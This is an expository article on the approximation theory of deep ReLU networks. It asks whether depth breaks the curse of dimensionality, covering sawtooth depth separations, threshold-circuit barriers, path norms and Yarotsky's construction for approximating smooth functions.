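# Do Deep ReLU Networks Break the Curse of Dimensionality?

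## What is the curse of dimensionality, and what would count as breaking it?

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the resources a task needs to reach a given accuracy as the number of input variables increases. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in the 1950s and illustrated it with a grid. A grid with points a tenth apart in the unit cube has about 10^10 points in 10 dimensions and 10^20 in 20, so visiting every point quickly becomes impractical for a computer as the dimension grows.

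The same arithmetic applies to optimisation, numerical integration and function approximation. In function approximation, we start with a target function f, which takes d numbers and returns one, and look for a manageable function g that stays close to it. Deep neural networks do this with thousands or millions of input variables, far too many for a grid. Montanelli and Du (2019), in *New Error Bounds for Deep ReLU Networks Using Sparse Grids*, rank the question of when and why depth lessens or breaks the curse among the most important theoretical problems about such networks. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as breaking it.

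### ReLU networks and their weights

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function σ(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies σ to the result. A ReLU network stacks neurons in layers, so that on an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) it computes

h₀ = x,  h_k = σ(A_k h_{k−1} + b_k) for k = 1, …, L,  g(x) = a·h_L + c.

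Each A_k is a matrix, each b_k is a vector, and σ acts on each coordinate separately. The L layers that apply σ are the hidden layers, and L is the depth of the network. The width is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) also counts only hidden layers, but *Neural Network Theory* (Petersen, 2022) includes the output, so the same network has L + 1 layers by its count.

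The weights are the entries of all the A_k and b_k, together with a and c, and W is the number of weights. With 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the first hidden layer has 550 weights, the second 2,550 and the output 51, so W = 3,151. Petersen counts only the nonzero entries, so a missing connection doesn't add to the count.

An architecture specifies how the neurons are connected but not the weights. Choosing the weights determines one function, though different choices can give the same function. For example, doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and constant term while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing, because max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z). Petersen therefore treats the network (a list of matrices and vectors) and the function it computes as separate objects. Approximation theorems typically assert that some choice of weights approximates a given function f well.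 Their proofs often use full knowledge of f to write down such weights, which are called constructed weights. Learned weights are those found by an algorithm that has only samples of f.

### Two errors and one class of functions

There are two common ways to measure how far g is from f. The uniform error is the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs x. The mean-square error is the square root of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|². On the unit cube, the uniform error is at least as large as the mean-square error, and it can be far larger. If g equals f except for a spike of height 1 over a region of volume 0.0001, the uniform error is 1 while the mean-square error is at most 0.01. A bound on the uniform error is therefore a stronger guarantee than the same bound on the mean-square error, but a proof that no network has a small uniform error doesn't rule out one with a small mean-square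 error.

Useful approximation results need some assumption about the function, and the standard one is smoothness. For a whole number r, the smoothness class contains all functions on the unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order r, including the function itself, stay between −1 and 1. This class is a ball in a Sobolev space. Results about it usually concern the worst-case error. Each f in the class has a best approximation g among the functions that a network with W weights can compute, and the worst-case error is the largest error of these best approximations over all f in the class. If it falls like W^(−p), then p is the approximation rate.

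### Counting grid points

Suppose that f is Lipschitz, meaning its rate of change is bounded, and specifically that it changes by no more than the largest change in any single coordinate. If we divide each side of the cube into ten equal parts, we get 10^d small cubes, and we can store the value of f at one corner of each. Every input differs from the corner of its small cube by at most 0.1 in any coordinate, so these 10^d stored values approximate f to within 0.1 everywhere.

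Sampling at the centres requires fewer values, since the cubes can then have side 0.2 and there are only 5^d of them. With fewer than 5^d sample points, at least one of these cubes has no sample point in its interior. A tent-shaped function fits inside that cube, rising from zero at the walls to 0.1 at the centre. This function and its negative are both zero at every sample point, so any method must return the same answer for both, and that answer is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. Therefore no method can guarantee an error below 0.1 with fewer than 5^d values, which is just under ten million for d = 10 and about 95 trillion for d = 20.

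Functions with more bounded derivatives need fewer cubes. By Taylor's theorem, a polynomial of degree r − 1 matches a function with r bounded derivatives up to an error of order h^r inside a cube of side h. An error of ε therefore allows h to be about ε^(1/r), which reduces the number of cubes from ε^(−d) to ε^(−d/r). Ignoring constants, ten variables at ε = 0.1 require 10^5 cubes when r = 2, compared with 10^10 when r = 1. But d is still in the exponent, so the count reaches 10^50 at d = 100 and r = 2. To keep the exponent d/r from growing with d, r must grow in proportion to d.

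Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions*, determined how the number of function values needed for a given uniform error ε on this smoothness class depends on both d and ε. For r = 1, the number lies between (c d/ε)^d and (C d/ε)^d for fixed constants c and C. The extra factor of d inside the brackets appears because changes along different coordinates can add up. For even r, the number is of order (√d · ε^(−1/r))^d, with matching upper and lower bounds once ε is small. This gives the familiar ε^(−d/r) dependence on ε, but for fixed ε the number also grows with d like d^(d/2), which is faster than exponential. Krieg's upper bound uses a regular grid with a small cluster of extra points around each grid point, close enough together that differences between the values approximate derivatives. A plain grid is therefore already close to the best possible sampling method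 on this class.

So far we have counted sampled values of f, not network weights. The weights can be chosen with full knowledge of f, so a thousand weights might carry more information than a thousand samples. Dmitry Yarotsky proved in 2017 that ReLU networks can at least match the grid, reaching error ε with about ε^(−d/r) weights, up to a logarithmic factor. This is an approximation rate of r/d. At this rate, with d = 100 and r = 2, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 2^50, or roughly a thousand trillion.

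### Why universality does not settle it

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that networks with a single hidden layer and an S-shaped function in place of σ can approximate any continuous function on the cube to any accuracy. Later work extended this result, known as the universal approximation theorem, to every continuous σ that is not a polynomial, including ReLU. The theorem holds in any dimension.

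The universal approximation theorem guarantees a network for every f and ε but puts no limit on its width, so it is compatible with the curse in its worst form. Cybenko's proof goes by contradiction. If some continuous function could not be approximated, there would be a nonzero way of weighting the points of the cube (a signed measure) under which every possible neuron integrates to zero, and no such weighting exists. This argument doesn't construct a network, so it gives no bound on the number of neurons. Proofs that do construct one tend to rely on a grid. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction with two hidden ReLU layers that divides the cube into cells of side δ, small enough that f barely varies within a cell, and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons.

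### Three things "breaking the curse" can mean

Authors use "breaking the curse of dimensionality" for results of different strengths. The weakest is a dimension-free exponent, which means that the number of weights needed to reach error ε is at most C(d) · ε^(−p), where p is the same for every d but C(d) can depend on d in any way. A stricter version also requires C(d) to grow no faster than a fixed power of d. The strictest, feasible learning, also requires the number of samples and the computing time needed to find the weights to stay modest as d grows.

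The first two standards can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that some class of functions needs 2^d ε^(−2) weights. The exponent of ε is −2 in every dimension, so halving the error always multiplies the number of weights by four, which breaks the curse by the weakest standard. But at ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the class still needs about 10^32 weights. The table compares this formula with the grid count for r = 2 and with a formula that is polynomial in d. The first three columns of numbers are for ε = 0.1.

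| Weights needed | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 100 | Factor for halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε^(−d/2) | 10^5 | 10^10 | 10^50 | 2^(d/2) |
| 2^d ε^(−2) | about 10^5 | about 10^8 | about 10^32 | 4 |
| d² ε^(−2) | 10^4 | 4 × 10^4 | 10^6 | 4 |

This also happens in actual approximation problems. Novak and Woźniakowski (2009), in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*, studied functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives of every order exist and lie between −1 and 1. The uniform error falls faster than any power of 1/n, where n is the number of measurements taken of the function (function values, averages or any other linear quantities). Yet with fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements, the smallest worst-case error is exactly 1, the same as answering "zero" without measuring anything. For d = 100, the fast rate is therefore of no use until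 n reaches at least 2^50.

Their proof resembles the tent argument, but uses polynomials instead of tents. The polynomials are linear in each of the sums x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on. Each sum ranges over an interval of length 2, and the slope of a straight line on such an interval cannot exceed the line's largest absolute value there. So no derivative of such a polynomial exceeds the polynomial's own largest absolute value, and every one of these polynomials with maximum absolute value 1 belongs to the class. The polynomials form a space of dimension 2^⌊d/2⌋. With fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements, some nonzero polynomial in the space gives zero on every measurement. When it is scaled to have maximum absolute value 1, it and its negative give the same measurements, so any method has an error of at least 1 on one of them.

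Under the standard definition, given by Novak and Woźniakowski, a problem is polynomially tractable if the number of measurements needed to reach error ε in dimension d is at most C ε^(−p) d^q, where C, p and q don't depend on ε or d. The corresponding requirement for networks puts the same bound on the number of weights.

The usual notation makes it easy to miss whether a result meets this demand, because O(ε^(−p)) hides a constant that, in this literature, often depends on d. Montanelli and Du's theorem, for functions with bounded mixed derivatives, moves d from the exponent of ε to the exponent of a logarithm, but they warn in a footnote that the remaining constant still depends exponentially on d. They claim only that the curse is "lessened", which seems the right word. Petersen uses "overcome" more loosely, for any case in which an extra assumption on the target keeps the dimension from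 severely worsening the rate. Readers who see "overcomes the curse" in an abstract should therefore check the constant first.

A small W does not guarantee that learning is feasible. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss networks that replace ReLU with more exotic functions, such as combinations of rounding down and exponentials. Some of these networks reach errors that shrink exponentially with the width, but that does not show that anyone could recover the required weights from data, or even store them precisely enough. Jiao and colleagues therefore distinguish between approximation, statistical and computational tractability.

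### Where the error of a trained network comes from

A short calculation makes that separation exact. Suppose that an algorithm receives m random inputs together with the exact values of f there. For any network g, let R(g) be the average of |g(x) − f(x)|² over the whole distribution of inputs, and R_m(g) the average over the m samples. Training can only work on R_m, because R involves values of f that the algorithm never sees. Call the network it returns ĝ, and let g* be any other network with the same architecture. Then

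R(ĝ) = [R(ĝ) − R_m(ĝ)] + [R_m(ĝ) − R_m(g*)] + [R_m(g*) − R(g*)] + R(g*).

Choose g* to be the best network the architecture allows. The last term is then the approximation error, the part that would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. The first and third brackets compare an average over all inputs with an average over the sample. Neither can exceed the largest such gap for any network of this architecture, which is the estimation error (Jiao and colleagues call it statistical error). The middle bracket is at most the amount by which R_m(ĝ) exceeds the lowest value that any weights could reach on the sample, and this is the optimisation error. Altogether

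R(ĝ) ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error.

A theorem that constructs weights with uniform error ε bounds the approximation error by ε² but doesn't bound the other two errors. Reducing one error can also increase another. Adding weights lowers the approximation error, but it also allows more functions that match f on every sample and are badly wrong between samples, so the estimation error tends to rise unless m rises too.

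Optimisation error is the part that theoretical analyses most often leave out. Jiao and colleagues note that many analyses set it to zero, which assumes that training finds the best possible fit to the sample. In general R_m is not a convex function of the weights, so an algorithm can stop at a point where the gradient vanishes while much better weights exist elsewhere. A proof that a good setting of 10,000 weights exists does not rule out that finding it takes time exponential in d.

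## What can a deep network represent cheaply that a shallow one cannot?

A network with one hidden layer can only add the outputs of its units together, while a deeper network can also apply one function to the output of another. Repeating this a few times produces functions that a network with one hidden layer can match only with a very large number of units. The standard example has just one input variable.

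### Folding an interval

The tent map T rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero everywhere else. Three ReLU units compute it:

T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2) + 2σ(x − 1).

The unit σ(x) gives the graph a slope of 2 from x = 0 to x = 1/2. The next unit switches on at x = 1/2 and changes the slope to −2, and the last switches on at x = 1 and changes the slope to 0.

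Applying T to its own output doubles the number of linear pieces from two to four. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) climbs to 1 and comes back to 0. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) makes a second tooth. Each further application doubles the number of pieces again, because every existing piece runs between 0 and 1 and T folds it in the middle into two pieces, each twice as steep. After s applications, the result is the sawtooth function, with 2^s linear pieces, 2^(s−1) teeth and slopes of ±2^s.

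Each application uses one hidden layer of three units, so ten applications use 30 units in ten layers, with 118 weights, and produce 1,024 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer and one input, each unit can bend the graph at only one point. The ten-fold sawtooth bends at 1,023 points between 0 and 1, so the shallow network needs at least 1,023 units and more than 3,000 weights. At s = 20, the deep network uses 60 units, while the shallow one needs more than a million.

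### Telgarsky's theorems

This comparison asks the shallow network to reproduce the sawtooth exactly, and a smaller one might still come close. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, ruled that out with a classification problem. Take the 2^s points i/2^s for i = 0, 1, …, 2^s − 1, and label each point 0 if i is even and 1 if i is odd. A network assigns a point to class 1 if its output there is at least 1/2. The theorem says that some ReLU network with two units in each of 2s layers classifies every point correctly, while every ReLU network with L layers of at most w units, where

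w ≤ 2^((s−3)/L − 1),

gets at least one sixth of the points wrong. (The deep network has 2s layers because Telgarsky writes the tent as σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2)), which applies σ twice.) For s = 43, a network of 172 units in 86 layers makes no mistakes. A network with two layers needs more than 524,288 units in at least one of them to get its error below one sixth.

A year later, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) replaced the points with the whole unit cube. For all whole numbers k ≥ 1 and d ≥ 1, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 units and d + 4 distinct parameters can compute the function f of d variables that applies the sawtooth with s = k³ + 4 to the first coordinate. For every ReLU network g with at most k layers and at most 2^k units, the average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the cube is at least 1/64. The uniform error and the mean-square error (in this report,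 the square root of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|²) are never smaller than this average, so they are also at least 1/64.

The theorem uses k³ because it also covers shallower networks built from other units, such as maxima and piecewise polynomials. If it covered only ReLU networks, about k² compositions would be enough.

### Why a network with few layers misses the teeth

The proof of the 2015 theorem counts linear pieces. If f has p pieces and g has q, their sum can bend only where f or g bends, so it has at most p + q pieces. The composition f(g(x)) can have up to pq pieces, because g(x) may pass through all p pieces of f along each straight piece of g.

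A network alternates these two operations. Since σ has two pieces, so does each unit in the first layer. A weighted sum of w such units has at most 2w pieces, and applying σ at most doubles that number. Repeating this argument for each layer shows that a network with L layers of w units has at most (2w)^L pieces. Because L is the exponent and w is only in the base, adding layers raises this limit much faster than adding units does.

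It remains to show that a function with too few pieces makes many mistakes. A straight piece crosses the level 1/2 at most once. A function with p pieces therefore cuts the line into at most 2p intervals and gives all the points in any one interval the same label. Let n = 2^s be the number of points. The intervals that contain no more than two points account for at most 4p of them. Every other interval contains three or more points whose true labels alternate, so a single label is wrong for at least a third of them. The share of mistakes is at least

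(n − 4p)/(3n).

Telgarsky's condition on w is equivalent to (2w)^L ≤ n/8. Then 4p is at most n/2, so the share of mistakes is at least 1/6.

On the cube, fixing every coordinate except x₁ makes the shallow network a function of one variable, so the same kind of count applies. The teeth all have the same height and width, so missing a fixed share of them adds a fixed amount to the average error. This remains true after averaging over the other coordinates.

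### One hidden layer against two

Mukherjee and Talukdar point out that this advantage already appears in one dimension, so it does not depend on high-dimensional geometry. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a separation that does depend on the dimension d. They use an approximately radial function, whose value depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. A small network with two hidden layers can express it, but a network with one hidden layer cannot get below a certain constant error unless its width is exponential in d. The result holds for ReLU, S-shaped units and units that output only 0 or 1.

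*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents a construction that needs few units because one-variable functions are easy to approximate. If a one-variable function has slope at most C, a single hidden layer can approximate it to within ε by using about C/ε units to interpolate between points. The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + … + x_d², is a sum of one-variable functions, so one hidden layer can approximate it too. A second hidden layer then turns the squared distance into the required value.

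The proof of the lower bound uses Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. A unit σ(a·x + b) varies only in the direction a, so all its waves point along one line. A single hidden layer of w units therefore has waves along only w lines. The input distribution used in the proof thickens these lines into tubes. A rapidly oscillating radial function has waves spread equally over all directions, and each tube contains a share of them that is exponentially small in the dimension d.

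The input distribution matters a good deal here. Eldan and Shamir use one with heavy tails, so inputs far from the origin are not very rare. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) contrasts this with a theorem of Hsu and colleagues, which shows that when inputs are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function with a bounded Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy. A target that is hard for one hidden layer must therefore be steeper or have differently distributed inputs.

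### The circuit barrier, and what happened to it in 2026

Telgarsky compares networks with a few layers to networks whose depth grows with the problem, and Eldan and Shamir compare one hidden layer with two. For ten years nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had two or more hidden layers. One explanation, from Vardi and Shamir's *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020), is that most such proofs would also settle old open problems about threshold circuits. These circuits are networks that take inputs of 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

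*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) gives a simple way to simulate threshold circuits with ReLU networks. For an integer z, σ(z + 1) − σ(z) is 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 if z ≤ −1, so two ReLU units can replace one threshold unit. A ReLU network can therefore simulate any threshold circuit using at most twice the circuit's depth. This means that any proof that polynomial-size ReLU networks of some depth cannot compute a given 0-or-1 function also proves that polynomial-size threshold circuits of at most half that depth cannot compute it.

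Vardi and Shamir's theorem extends the connection to real-valued functions and to approximation, under some regularity conditions on the target and the inputs. These papers count the output as a layer, so their "depth 3" means two hidden layers. The consequences below count only hidden layers.

| Hidden layers in the shallower network | What an exponential gap to some larger fixed number would prove about threshold circuits |
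|---|---|
| 2 | nothing major that anyone knows of |
| 3 | depth 2, with unrestricted weights, is weaker than some larger fixed depth |
| 4 | depth 3 is weaker than some larger fixed depth |
| L ≥ 5 | depth L − 1 is weaker than some larger fixed depth |

The last row is especially difficult. Razborov and Rudich showed that a broad family of arguments, including most known proofs of circuit lower bounds, cannot prove such bounds for circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, assuming those functions exist. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute the leading candidates. But circuit theory and network theory do not match exactly. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi et al., 2021) notes that Telgarsky's theorem has no known counterpart for threshold circuits.

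Two papers from the summer of 2026 avoid the barrier without removing it. Krishnan and Mossel study exact computation with d inputs of 0 or 1. Their target is the product of √pᵢ over every i with xᵢ = 1, where pᵢ is the i-th prime. A network that reads one input per layer computes this product with two units in each of d hidden layers. With L hidden layers of width w, where w is at least d, the number of paths from input to output is of order w^(L+1). For each input, the network's output is the sum of the weight products along some of these paths. But the 2^d possible values of the target are linearly independent over the rational numbers, so sums of fewer than 2^d fixed numbers cannot produce them all. Hence w^(L+1) must be at least of order 2^d. As Krishnan and Mossel note, this argument depends entirely on exactness. If only the first N binary digits of the product are needed, a threshold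 circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute them.

Safran's theorem gives a gap between networks with L and L + 1 hidden layers at every depth, even if the shallower network only has to approximate the function. For each L ≥ 1 and d ≥ 2, there is a function with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1 that a network with L + 1 hidden layers computes with width at most C·d⁴, where C is a fixed constant. Every network with L hidden layers and width up to 2^d/(2dL) has an average squared error of at least 1/24 on this function, whatever its weights, which is a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.2. For d = 50 and L = 2, a network with two hidden layers therefore needs a width of more than about 5.6 trillion to get below that error.

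The proof uses 2^d small copies of a function that is hard for networks with one fewer hidden layer. It places the copies in tiny cubes around the corners of a large cube, after moving each corner slightly so that no hyperplane meets more than d of the tiny cubes. Each first-layer unit switches between zero and nonzero output along a hyperplane, so w units can switch inside at most wd of the 2^d copies. On every other copy, the first layer is a linear map plus a constant and can be merged into the second. The network must then approximate the original hard function with one fewer hidden layer, and the argument repeats until no hidden layers are left.

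Safran has to make the copies exponentially small to fit them between hyperplanes. Keeping the Lipschitz constant at 1 then requires enlarging them again, which puts every input at least 2^(cLd³) from the origin, for some constant c > 0. Vardi and Shamir's reduction does not apply because it requires most inputs to lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. Rescaling the inputs to bring them closer would make the target's slope exponentially large.

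So the gap in the theory of ReLU networks has closed, but the barrier remains for targets and inputs of moderate scale. Safran suggests comparing networks with two and three hidden layers next, since that case has no known consequences for circuits. Safran has already proved a separation between the two for exact computation on the cube [−1, 1]^d. The target has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d, and a network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer to compute it.

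### Charging for the size of the weights

All these theorems measure a network's size by its number of units and put no limit on the weights. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) argue that the sawtooth's advantage depends on this choice. They instead measure a ReLU network by its path norm, which is found by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each route from input to output and adding up the products. A function's norm at a given depth is roughly the smallest path norm with which networks of that depth can compute it or come arbitrarily close, regardless of how many units they have.

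For functions of one variable on [−1, 1], extra layers can reduce this norm by at most a factor of 2. The proof uses a quantity that combines the total change in a function's slope with the function's values and slopes at the two endpoints. This quantity is at most 2 for the linear functions that enter the first layer. Neither applying σ nor taking the weighted sums that the norm allows can increase it, so it is still at most 2 after any number of layers.

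The cost of the sawtooth follows directly. With one hidden layer, the norm is at least the sum of all the changes in slope. The s-fold sawtooth has 2^s − 1 bends between 0 and 1, and the slope changes by 2·2^s at each. Halving the sum to allow for depth gives a norm of at least

(2^s − 1)·2^s

for networks of any depth. The ten-fold sawtooth, with its 30 units, has a norm of more than a million.

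The teeth appear only because each layer stretches its input by a factor of 2, so ten layers stretch it by a factor of 1,024. If we scale the tent down to aT with a ≤ 1/2, its output never exceeds 1/2, the point where the next tent would fold it. Composing aT with itself then gives a single tent, which shrinks with each composition if a < 1/2 and keeps its height if a = 1/2.

This doesn't contradict Telgarsky's theorems, which are about the number of units. Telgarsky had already warned in the 2015 paper that a statistical analysis based on Lipschitz constants could "inadvertently erase the benefits of depth", since the sawtooth's Lipschitz constant is exactly 2^s. But the objection limits what we can conclude from the sawtooth about training methods that keep weights small. It also extends to several variables, because a function of small norm cannot oscillate much along any straight line,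 which rules out many of the targets used in depth separations.

The choice of norm also matters. Nakhleh and Nowak cite work by Parkinson and colleagues in which some separations between one and two hidden layers still hold when networks are measured by the sum of squared weights. They reply that this sum understates how weights compound across layers, since doubling every weight in a ten-layer network without constant terms multiplies the sum by only 4 but the output by 1,024. Even under their own norm, depth keeps some advantage when d > 1, because certain pyramid-shaped functions have a finite norm with two hidden layers but an infinite norm with one.

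### What this means for the curse

Telgarsky's theorems have little bearing on the curse of dimensionality. The exponential quantity in them is the number of teeth, which does not grow with d, and the target depends on only one variable. They also concern one special function for each k, whereas an approximation rate requires that a small network can approximate every function in a class. Telgarsky showed in 2016 that such special functions are rare. The sawtooth network correctly labels about 2^(k³) points with alternating labels, but if we label only about k⁹ points at random, networks of the same size will usually get at least a quarter of them wrong.

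The results of Eldan and Shamir and of Safran give functions that require exponentially many units in shallow networks as the dimension d grows, but not in slightly deeper ones. Each result covers only one function per dimension at one fixed accuracy, so there is no rate in ε, and the rest of the class needs no fewer units.

The sawtooth is also far too steep to belong to the smoothness class. Dividing it by 2^s brings it into the class with r = 1, but its values then never exceed 2^(−s), so a network that always outputs zero is accurate to within 2^(−s). Depth therefore helps only when the target error ε is smaller than 2^(−s). Near this threshold, a deep network needs about 3·log₂(1/ε) units, while a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of 1/ε. This reduction in units is useful if sawtooths can serve as parts of other functions, as they do in Yarotsky's 2017 construction, which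 adds scaled sawtooths together to compute x².

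## How does a deep ReLU network approximate a smooth function, and at what cost?

Within a small region a smooth function is close to a polynomial, and polynomials consist of sums and products. A ReLU network can add exactly but can only approximate a product, because every function it computes is piecewise linear. The network size needed to approximate a smooth function therefore depends on the size needed to approximate multiplication. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, found that with Telgarsky's sawtooth a very small network can do this, and used the sawtooth to approximate squares, then products, then Taylor polynomials. Liang and Srikant published overlapping results at almost the same time, for networks that also contain threshold units.

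### Squaring with sawtooths

We can approximate the curve y = x² on [0, 1] by joining its points at x = 0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k, …, 1 with straight lines. Between neighbouring x-values a and b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest halfway, where it equals (b − a)²/4. Since b − a = 2^(−k), the largest error is 2^(−2k−2).

Now compare this with the coarser version, which has marks 2^(−(k−1)) apart. Each new mark lies halfway between two old ones, and there the old line was too high by 4^(−k). The amount is the same at every new mark because x² curves equally everywhere. The correction is therefore 4^(−k) at the new marks, 0 at the old ones and straight in between, which is a sawtooth scaled by 4^(−k). Starting from the line y = x and correcting k times gives

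x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − T_k(x)/4^k,

where T_s is the tent map composed with itself s times. With k = 5 the error is at most 2^(−12), or 1/4096. At x = 0.3, for instance, the five sawtooths take the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.09023 instead of 0.09.

The network computes each sawtooth from the previous one, so k hidden layers are enough. Jiao and colleagues use five units per layer: three compute the tent, one carries x forward and one holds the running total. E and Wang (2018), in *Exponential Convergence of the Deep Neural Network Approximation for Analytic Functions*, use two units per layer by allowing connections that skip layers.

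At k = 5, depth has no advantage. The best straight line on an interval of length h differs from x² by up to h²/8. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs at least 22 units for an error of 1/4096, and the deep network has 25. But each further layer of five units divides the deep network's error by four, while the shallow network has to double in size to do the same. At k = 10, the deep network has 50 units and the shallow one needs at least 724.

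### From squares to products

Multiplication follows from the identity xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. The squaring network works only on [0, 1], so the inputs need rescaling first. If neither x nor y exceeds M in absolute value, then

xy = 2M² · [(|x + y|/2M)² − (|x|/2M)² − (|y|/2M)²],

and all three numbers to be squared lie between 0 and 1. Absolute values cost two units each, since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). If each square is accurate to within η, the product is accurate to within 6M²η. With M = 1 and five sawtooths per square, that is about 0.0015. (Yarotsky's paper has M²/8 where 2M² belongs, a slip that affects only the constants.)

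Approximating the product to within ε thus takes a number of units and layers proportional to ln(1/ε), plus a constant that depends on M. The approximate product is also exactly zero whenever x or y is zero, because one square vanishes and the other two cancel. This property keeps errors from accumulating in the next step.

### A polynomial at every grid point

Yarotsky divides each side of the unit cube into N equal parts, which gives (N + 1)^d grid points, and places a bump function at each one. In one dimension the bump is a trapezoid that equals 1 up to a distance of 1/(3N) from its grid point and then falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 2/(3N). Neighbouring trapezoids overlap only in the middle third of the gap between their grid points, and there they add up to 1. In d dimensions the bump is the product of d trapezoids, one for each coordinate. These bumps add up to 1 everywhere in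 the cube, and at most 2^d of them are nonzero at any input.

At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of f of degree r − 1. Multiply it by the bump there, and add up the results over the whole grid. The sum, f₁, is a blend of the Taylor polynomials from nearby grid points. For any f in the smoothness class, Yarotsky bounds its uniform error by

|f(x) − f₁(x)| ≤ 2^d · d^r / (r! · N^r).

Half of the permitted error ε goes to this step, which leads to the choice

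N = (2^(d+1) · d^r / (r! · ε))^(1/r), rounded up.

The other half covers the network's imperfect multiplication. Multiplied out, f₁ is a sum of at most d^r · (N + 1)^d terms (for d ≥ 2). Each term is a coefficient times a product of at most d + r − 1 piecewise-linear factors: the d trapezoids and up to r − 1 distances from the grid point. One small network computes each product by chaining multiplications, and all the small networks sit side by side. Because a product with a zero factor comes out as exactly zero, only the terms from the 2^d nearby grid points contribute any error. It is enough for each multiplication to be accurate to within

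δ = ε / (2^(d+1) · d^r · (d + r)).

The factor 2^(d+1) has little effect here, since the number of units needed for a multiplication depends only on ln(1/δ). With d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.1, δ is about 4 × 10^(−8), and 17 sawtooths per square are enough for this accuracy. Each small network then has fewer than 3,000 units.

Yarotsky's theorem follows from counting the layers and weights. For every d, r and ε, a single architecture can approximate every function in the smoothness class to within ε. It has at most c · (ln(1/ε) + 1) layers and c · ε^(−d/r) · (ln(1/ε) + 1) weights, where the constant c depends on d and r.

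The target f affects only the last set of weights, the coefficients in the final sum. These are the values and derivatives of f at the grid points, divided by factorials. The hidden layers are the same for every f. In this respect the network is close to a classical grid method that uses ReLU units to evaluate the local polynomials.

### Where the dimension survives

The curse of dimensionality remains in the number of grid points. For d = 10, r = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives N = 1,012, so the grid has 1,013^10 points, or about 10^30.

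It is worth taking this number apart. When r = 2, the formula reduces to N² = 2^d · d²/ε, so for d = 10

N^10 = 2^50 · 10^10 · 10^5.

Only the last factor is the theorem's ε^(−d/r). The remaining 10^25 is part of the constant c. Of this, 10^10 is d^d and comes from the bound on the Taylor remainder, which allows for changes along all ten coordinates at once. The other factor, 2^50 or about 10^15, comes from the 2^d in the error bound, where Yarotsky sums the errors of all 2^d overlapping polynomials.

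The factor 2^d is avoidable because the bumps add up to 1, which makes f₁ a weighted average of Taylor polynomials, so its error cannot exceed the largest error among them. Dropping this factor gives N = 32 and about 1.5 × 10^15 grid points. Each bump also vanishes at a distance of 2/(3N), whereas the proof allows for 1/N. Accounting for this too reduces N to 22 and the grid to about 4 × 10^13 points. The 10^30 guaranteed by this proof is therefore far from the smallest possible size, but (N + 1)^d is still exponential in d after both changes.

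Later proofs have much better constants. The theorem that Jiao and colleagues use has an error bound whose leading factor is polynomial in d, although the width still contains 3^d. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removed that as well. Networks with width of order w and depth of order L reach a uniform error of at most

C · (w² · L² · ln w)^(−r/d),

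and both C and the constants hidden in "of order" grow only polynomially with d. This sounds like the end of the exponential constant, but C multiplies the error, not the size. To find the size needed for a given ε, we have to raise C/ε to the power d/r, which makes even a modest C exponential again when r is fixed.

### What depth buys

Yarotsky's networks get deeper as ε shrinks. If the number of hidden layers L stays fixed instead, approximating any nonlinear function with continuous second derivatives to within ε takes at least

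c · ε^(−1/(2L))

units, where c > 0 depends on the function and on L. (Yarotsky writes the exponent as −1/(2(L − 2)), because that paper counts the input and the output as layers.)

The proof uses only the piece-counting argument behind Telgarsky's theorems. A nonlinear function curves along some line segment in the cube. Suppose that, after rescaling, the segment has length 2 and the second derivative along it is at least a > 0. A network with U units and L hidden layers has at most (2U)^L linear pieces on the segment, so at least one piece has length 2/(2U)^L or more. The network is linear on that piece but the function is curved, so the error is at least (a/4) · (2U)^(−2L). Solving for U gives the bound.

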